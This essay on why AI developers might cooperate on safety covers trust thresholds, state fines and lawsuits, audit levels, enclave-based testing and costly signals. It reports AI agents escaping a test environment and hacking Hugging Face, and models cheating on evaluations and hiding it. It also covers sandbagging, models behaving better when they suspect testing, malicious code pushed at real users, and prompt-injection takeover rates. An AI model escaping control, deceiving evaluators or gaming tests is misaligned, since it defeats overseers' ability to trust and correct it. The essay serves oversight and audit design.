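### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave the first full statement of this reasoning for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They counted a company as cooperating if it develops AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too, and identified five factors that make this more likely. The stag hunt from the first section shows how the factors work. In that game, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 2/3 sure that its rival will too, because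 it gains 1 if the rival holds back and loses 2 if the rival doesn't.

| Factor | Meaning | Change to the stag hunt | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is more confident that others will hold back | None | Still 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Holding back together is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
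| Low advantage | Racing against a rival who holds back gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse for everyone | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

With low exposure, for example, a developer that holds back loses 2 − 1 = 1 if it is wrong and gains 1 if it is right, so it needs to be only 50% sure. Much of the paper's practical advice follows from this, because someone may be able to change what rivals stand to win or lose even if nobody can make them like each other.

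Askell and colleagues argued that drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, developers themselves struggle to measure it, and the harm may fall on people who bought nothing. Very fast progress would also make AI development more like a game played once. They thought some forgiveness has strategic value, because a single misunderstanding could otherwise start a spiral of distrust. The permanent punishment in the repeated game would therefore be dangerous between real companies.

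For most of their paper, Askell and colleagues assumed as a worst case that companies cared only about profit, though they did not believe this. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, much as some of Falk and Kosfeld's students gave less when a partner showed distrust.

### Reputation and insurance

A developer that advertises its caution has a reputation to protect. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But events in 2026 suggest that customers do not punish accidents severely. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company's revenue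 rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September. New models and price cuts drove much of the growth, and revenue might have risen faster without the attack, but any penalty from customers was too small to stop the company from growing quickly.

AI developers also partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This is the shared downside on Askell and colleagues' list, and it gives careful developers a reason to want their rivals to be careful. Because the harm is shared, the developer that causes an accident bears only part of it.

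Insurance could do better in principle. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its client and charge a careless one more, so carelessness costs the client money even before an accident. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and afford the loss. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). So insurance may well encourage care over ordinary accidents but do little about the worst ones. Market incentives also push towards less care, as Anthropic indicated in the same filing when it warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

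Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the risk that AI could threaten humanity. Fear of shareholder lawsuits encourages such candour, but a company can also protect itself by listing everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors can therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic considers these dangers possible, but they learn much less about which ones it considers likely.

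### What the state laws cost a liar

Three American states have passed laws that allow fines for large AI developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. In practice, "large" means having more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. These laws make a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, at least until it changes them. The Californian text (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) and the New York text (New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) both let a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

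California and New York also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither state punishes a developer for a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but the laws therefore give outsiders more reason to believe that a developer is sincere than that it is right.

| Law | Maximum fine for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
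|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million | $3 million |

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Anthropic, with revenue of about $17 billion that quarter, takes in that much about every 8 minutes. A lie that raised OpenAI's revenue by 1% for one day would bring in about $1.1 million, so the gain would exceed the largest first fine even if the state were certain to catch the lie. The fines are also shrinking relative to the companies' revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue rate at $13 billion in August 2025. At that rate, $1 million was about 40 minutes' revenue when California passed its law a month later.

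Lawmakers had considered larger fines. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* records that New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million. New York's original maximum for a repeat offence would still have been less than seven hours of OpenAI's revenue.

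Defenders of these laws can reply that the fine is the smallest part of the punishment. If a court found that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk, its competitors and anybody else suing it could use the finding against it. The laws also make a lie more likely to be discovered, which matters as much as punishment in the repeated game. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, and neither of the other two states has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

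The reporting duty would not cover many near misses, though. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a developer that loses control of a model without any death, injury or catastrophic damage has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, and did so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### The states' lawsuits

Older laws against deceiving consumers may frighten developers more. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. The states allege that OpenAI misled users about how adequately it had tested ChatGPT while weakening safeguards to make money,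 according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Most of the alleged harm is to teenagers and other vulnerable users, but the states also cite AI agents that hacked other companies. They want penalties, court orders and some of OpenAI's profits. They also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports.

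OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that no system is perfect, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI also said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the July attack, but outsiders could not check this safety claim.

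California sued a month later. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's October statement could still be true if all the other cases were less serious. But customers had no way to learn the number, whereas an attorney general could use subpoenas to get it.

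Bonta and OpenAI dispute how much he learned. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and sending little beyond public information and redacted messages. Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

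The amount OpenAI could owe depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. If each of a million misled users were one, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In June, Florida went further by naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Personal liability could worry an executive who regards corporate fines as a business expense.

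The lawsuits may also discourage candour. OpenAI had publicly called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, and mentions that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that warning less is safer. The remedy would be to punish false reassurance much more heavily than frank warnings, but a company cannot be sure that a court will do this.

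Delay is another weakness. Four months passed between the attack and California's suit, and a judgment could take years. In the repeated game with *d* at 0.8, a one-in-four chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating if punishment starts in the next round. If punishment starts two rounds after that, the chance has to be about 39%. A developer that expects to have superintelligence before the appeals are over will not worry much about them.

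### When a company cannot pay

Even if courts acted quickly and reliably, they could not make a company pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Askell and colleagues applied it to AI, suggesting that companies will give too little weight to catastrophes whose damages would exceed what they could pay.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $5 billion precaution would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion to society, so it is worth taking. But a company worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI is raising money, can lose at most $1.25 trillion. The precaution is therefore worth only 0.001 × $1.25 trillion = $1.25 billion to its owners, who would rather not spend the $5 billion. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the threat of damages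 would give them no reason to take the precaution.

Executives want to survive too, which is probably the best reason to expect some care from every developer. But this is a coincidence of interests in Hardin's sense, and outsiders have no influence over it. It also protects the public only to the extent that executives believe in the danger. Even executives who fear extinction can choose to race if they think a rival would be more reckless.

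Another reply is to make companies pay for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster. If a near miss had a 1% chance of becoming the $10 trillion catastrophe, the company would pay 1% of that, or $100 billion. The largest developers could afford this, so the threat would be real. But nobody knows whether the chance was 1% or 0.01%, and damages that large would give a company a strong reason to hide its near misses.

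States can also penalise carelessness before it causes a catastrophe, as they already do when they fine a developer for ignoring its own framework. These fines can stay within what a company is able to pay, but they would have to be far larger than they are now. If a developer saves $5 billion by skipping a precaution and the state is certain to notice, a $5 billion fine is enough to deter it. If the state has only a one-in-four chance of noticing, the fine must be at least $20 billion. Anthropic could pay that, since it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

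## The case for trusting only what outsiders have checked

Fines and lawsuits deter a developer from lying about safety only if someone is likely to notice the lie, and they do little about a developer that has honestly misjudged its own model. Outside checks can help catch both lies and honest mistakes. Some people therefore think others should believe a safety claim only as far as outsiders have verified it.

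*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early and detailed case for this view. Its 59 authors included several people from OpenAI, among them Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not the manufacturer's advertising about safety. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We take safety seriously" would fail this test. "No model leaves the company until the safety team has signed a release form" would pass, because people could check whether the form exists.

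The report recommended ten ways to make claims easier to check. Some were institutional, such as outside audits and red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Others involved software, such as keeping logs that an investigator can follow, or hardware, such as measuring exactly how much computing power a project used. OpenAI said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the recommendations. The authors conceded that nobody can verify every important claim, and that verification alone would not make developers act responsibly.

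There is also an economic argument for verification. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but without outside checks both can make the same claims, so customers have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product. An audit lets the careful developer prove what it has done, even to people who distrust it.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent experts would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

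The authors want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer may run a riskier model internally than the one it sells. Outsiders would learn nothing about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 from a perfect audit of Fable 5.2, for example. A developer may also loosen a filter the week after the audit, combine safe components into an unsafe product, or protect its model weights poorly even though its public service is well guarded.

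Auditors therefore need private information from companies, such as versions of the model without safeguards and, for some questions, the weights. They also need training logs, incident reports, minutes of meetings, records of who used how much computing power, and interviews with staff. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, often on controlled premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the authors think the auditor should count the refusal against the developer.

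### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers of an audit know what it could have missed. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
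| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, a small team tests one system, reads a limited set of internal documents and talks to a few key staff. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But it accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so it cannot rule out that the company is hiding something or that its practices differ from its documents.

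AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read some of the training logs, interview staff in several departments and confirm that customers are using the same model they examined. They can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and policies the company doesn't follow. But they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

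At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they monitor the company's computing continuously for years. This should expose most things the company tries to hide, including large training runs. A very suspicious observer could still worry that someone had tampered with the monitoring tools or the chips.

AAL-4 is for that observer. Its auditors assume that a well-funded opponent is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These measures should reveal even small hidden training runs, though an evasion technique nobody has thought of might still work. AAL-4 is meant partly for agreements between the United States and China, where neither side would accept less.

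As of December 2025, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and tested a model once rather than following it as it changed. Access has improved somewhat since then. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting, almost employee-level access to a developer's systems and staff. That could support an AAL-2 audit or better, depending on what the evaluators can see, who pays them and what they may publish. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release with many restrictions removed, but it cannot approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous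 Behaviours*.

The fees are a minor obstacle, since several million dollars is about an hour of OpenAI's revenue. Developers have more reason to worry about leaked secrets, distracted staff and delay, and few people are qualified to do the work.

### Checking a claim about a dangerous ability

When a developer claims that its new model cannot give expert teams serious help with a biological weapon, the auditor should first make the developer say what result would prove the claim false. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 shows why. Graders estimated that the expert teams' work with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher danger threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody knew what number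 would have crossed the threshold.

Next, the auditor needs a version of the model without safety filters, since a filter would hide the ability in question. The auditor then runs tests that the developer has never seen, so the developer can't have trained the model to pass them. During these tests, skilled people try hard to get the model to perform as well as it can.

The scores still need checking, because models cheat. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, which can make a model appear more capable than it is. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor, which it tested on examples that people had already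 identified, and it treats the counts as minimums. Scores can also be too low. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

Finally, the auditor confirms that the tested model matches the released one and reports the result with its limits. For example, the auditor can fairly write "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks," but not "The model cannot do it," because three weeks of testing can't show that.

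### Checking a claim about safeguards

If the developer instead claims that its filters stop dangerous requests, the auditor first switches the filters off and finds requests that the model answers usefully. If the model can't answer a request usefully without the filters, its failure to answer with them on is not evidence that they work. The auditor then turns the filters back on and tries to get the chosen requests past them.

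The number of attacks limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%. But a rate of one in 10,000 would usually produce the same result, and a criminal with automated tools might make 10,000 attempts.

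Real attackers also learn from their failures, so a single round of fixed questions is too easy a test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how well models withstand repeated attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The tracker also measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Within 15 attacks, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Differences that large would be hard to guess from the companies' own assurances.

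The auditor has to repeat the attacks on each product and on any special version for large customers. The auditor also has to keep checking after release, because the company can change a filter at any time.

### Checking that a company followed its own procedure

To check a claim about a developer's internal conduct, an auditor mostly examines records and talks to people. Suppose a developer says that its safety team approves every model before release. The auditor reads the written procedure and lists the records it should have produced, such as test results, completed checklists and signed approvals. The auditor also checks the dates, since a form signed the day after release suggests that the approval was a formality. The auditor then repeats some of the tests and asks staff at several levels how the decision was actually made. Comparing records of computing use with the list of declared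 projects may reveal a model that never went through the procedure.

Sampling finds repeated breaches more easily than single ones. Suppose the company made 200 decisions under the procedure and broke it in ten of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random will miss all ten breaches about a third of the time. If the company broke the procedure only once, the auditor will miss the breach nine times in ten.

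An auditor could check Anthropic's 14-day promise about new models if it had the usage logs for those days. Someone would still have to judge what counts as safety research, but Anthropic would no longer make that judgment alone.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see their test questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to run the test without either side having to trust the other. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip can produce an attestation, a statement of exactly what software the enclave is running, signed with a secret key that nobody can extract.

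The process has three steps:

1. If the model is too large, the developer loads it into an enclave that compresses it. The enclave signs a record linking the compressed version to the original.
2. The developer and the auditor check an enclave's attestation, then send it the model and the test in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score, together with digital fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
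3. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the published one and stops if it doesn't. The customer receives each answer with a signed record that it came from the audited model.

The last step stops a developer from passing the test with one model and quietly selling another, which is hard to prevent with ordinary audits.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for a less compressed version outside the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.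 They expect enclaves on graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times. Frontier models are far larger, though, and the enclaves available in 2025 could not spread a model over several graphics chips. Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar system, but Brundage and colleagues note that it covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

Customers and auditors still have to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would let each outsider choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model. The signed score proves only that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, not that the test was good or that the developer has no other model.

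### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a problem. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the audit, and *c* the chance that the audit would expose the claim if it were false. Assume for simplicity that true claims always pass. A claim can then pass because it is true, with probability *p*, or because it is false and the audit missed it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). After a clean result, the probability that the claim is true is

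*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The rival developer described earlier could gain 10 or lose 40, and has a trust threshold of 0.8. If its initial confidence that Anthropic is delaying its training is 0.7, it should not delay its own. If an audit that would catch a false claim 20% of the time then finds nothing wrong, the rival's confidence rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.74, which is still below the threshold.

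| Chance of catching a false claim | Confidence after a clean audit | Expected result of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.70 | −5.0 |
| 20% | 0.74 | −2.8 |
| 60% | 0.85 | +2.7 |
| 90% | 0.96 | +7.9 |

The weak audit makes the rival more confident, but not enough to change what it should do. To raise the rival's confidence from 70% to the 80% threshold, an audit must catch at least 42% of false claims. A more hostile rival that starts at 30% needs an audit that catches 89%. If the threshold is 99% because a mistake would be catastrophic, even the rival that starts at 70% needs an audit that catches about 98%.

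These figures also depend on the auditor's honesty. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in fraud. If there is a 30% chance that an auditor will hide the problems they find, an audit that should expose 90% of false claims exposes only 63%, and the probability that a claim is true after a clean result is 0.86 rather than 0.96. A second audit helps a lot if it is independent, but very little if it repeats the first one's methods and misses the same problems.

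The value of *c* for an audit of an AI company has to be estimated. One way would be to plant false claims, or build models with known faults, and count how many of those claims or faults the auditors find.

### What behaviour cannot prove

For some claims, *c* may be close to zero however many tests the auditor runs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* about claims that a model lacks some hidden property. Governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives and will not escape control. Evaluators mostly supply behavioural evidence: they give a model tasks and record what it does. But a model that conceals a harmful objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one. In that case *c* is zero, and someone who was 70% confident before a thousand clean tests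 should still be 70% confident afterwards.

The authors accept behavioural testing for some purposes. One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, and repeated trials can measure bias or reliability. They object to using the same tests to prove the absence of something the model might be hiding. They call an assurance "fragile", even if it may be true, when independent people cannot reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

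They compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks seem to assume with the access evaluators usually get. None of their seven main examples matched on every claim. This comparison is weaker than the logical argument because it depends on their reading of what each document implies, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. California's SB 53, for example, mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework, which is much less than requiring proof that a model has no hidden objectives.

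The logical argument is sound, but it describes a model that recognises every test. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it believes nobody is testing it, and fails to recognise one test in 20. Each test then has a 2.5% chance of exposing it, and 100 tests have about a 92% chance. If the model fails to recognise only one test in 1,000, the chance for 100 tests falls to about 5%. Behavioural testing therefore loses its value gradually as models get better at spotting tests.

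### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One model that AISI tested before release considered in most cases that it might be being tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

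A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2, and found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

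A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task over a couple of days. But if they hold up, good scores in recognisable tests are weaker evidence of ordinary behaviour for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

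Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

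So bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Newer models behaved better in AISI's follow-up work, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, which should carry over to real use, or they may have known they were being watched. More tests of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the question, but evaluators can at least word their conclusions carefully. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and reported "no confirmed instances", which allows for sabotage they didn't find.

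### Evidence from training, internals and operations

Defenders of verification reply that auditors can examine training records instead of relying on behaviour in tests. These records show what a developer rewarded its model for doing. An auditor with the logs could have discovered that Anthropic was accidentally training on some models' written reasoning, however well those models behaved. The auditor would then know where to look for signs that the mistake had taught a model to hide something, though the logs alone would not show whether it had.

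Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns such as those that accompany deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, more than 90% of the flags will be false alarms. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have, and a developer could train a model to avoid being flagged without making it honest.

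Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three checks: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its safe behaviour depends on them, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Outsiders would repeat all three inside an enclave and publish the result even if the checks failed. They think that probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are practical now on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For models several times larger, running all three checks is not yet practical.

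Real use provides further evidence because it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that it combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for violations, and that it considers the combination more convincing than any one method. The drawback of waiting for evidence from real use is that harm may occur first.

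A developer could also make a claim that is easier to check. It may be impossible for anyone to verify that a model has no hidden objectives, but an auditor can test whether the developer's controls would stop the model from escaping by staging escape attempts and counting how many succeed. Seth and Sankarapu correctly object that this measures the controls and not the model. Still, for a neighbour or rival who mainly wants to avoid a disaster, knowing about the controls may be more useful, as long as they cover every copy of the model.

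How much an audit helps depends on whether the different kinds of evidence fail independently. Suppose an audit checks training records, internals and operations, and each check alone would expose a false claim 40% of the time. One clean check raises the rival's confidence in the claim from 0.70 to just under 0.80, slightly below the threshold at which it should delay. Three clean checks raise it to about 0.92 if their failures are independent. If a single trick by the developer or the model can defeat all three, the second and third checks add nothing, and the rival's confidence stays just below the threshold.

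## The case for a costly first move

An audit can begin only once a developer or government lets the auditors in, and rivals often have no agreement to do so. Some people argue that one side must then go first, by doing something a cheat would lose too much by copying. Outsiders can learn from this costly signal without knowing the people who sent it, as long as they can see that the action took place.

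A developer that plans to race can promise restraint as easily as one that means it, and it benefits if its rivals slow down in response. For this reason, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that public commitments to ethics cannot signal good intentions on their own. They are informative only if the companies that make them behave better.

### What a cheat would not pay

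Suppose that being believed is worth *B* to a developer. A trustworthy developer will make a gesture that costs it less than *B*, and a cheat will refuse to make one that costs it more than *B*. The gesture therefore separates the two when

cost to the trustworthy developer < *B* < cost to the cheat.

Suppose *B* is 10 and the gesture is a three-month delay to a product. The delay costs a trustworthy developer 4 in lost sales. A cheat would lose the same sales and also the lead it was counting on, for a total of 15. The trustworthy developer therefore gains 10 − 4 = 6 by delaying, while the cheat would lose 15 − 10 = 5. Only the trustworthy developer delays, so rivals who see the delay know that the developer is trustworthy.

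Now suppose that newspapers praise the delay and new customers bring in 6. The cheat's cost falls to 15 − 6 = 9, which is less than 10, so it delays too and gains 1. The trustworthy developer's cost falls to −2, so it would delay even if no rival were watching. Rivals see the same delay from both and can't tell which developer is trustworthy. A longer delay could make the signal informative again. If doubling the delay doubles the costs to 8 and 30 but the publicity is still worth 6, the net costs are 2 and 24, and only the trustworthy developer delays.

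The signal works because the gesture hurts a dishonest developer more than an honest one. If both place the same value on being believed, outsiders cannot tell them apart by a gesture that costs each the same amount, such as burning money.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer if they back down later, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff.

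Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tying hands as a commitment and a sunk cost as a signal. Tying hands changes what the sender will want to do later, whereas a sunk cost only reveals what the sender already wants. A developer that puts a promise in its published safety framework ties its hands under California's law, but the commitment is very weak because the maximum fine is $1 million.

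In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two respects: when the sender pays, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these gives four types. For instance, when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is what Quek calls an installment cost.

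*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, wrote the paper.

| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
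| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

They also counted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until a competitor had released something similar as an installment cost.

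Knowing what type of cost a signal carries isn't enough to tell whether it works. The signal must also cost dishonest developers more than honest ones. A dishonest developer can build a testing facility for the same price as anyone else and use it to improve its products. It can also sell a more interpretable model. Sustained verification comes closest to meeting the condition, because inspectors might discover what a dishonest developer is hiding.

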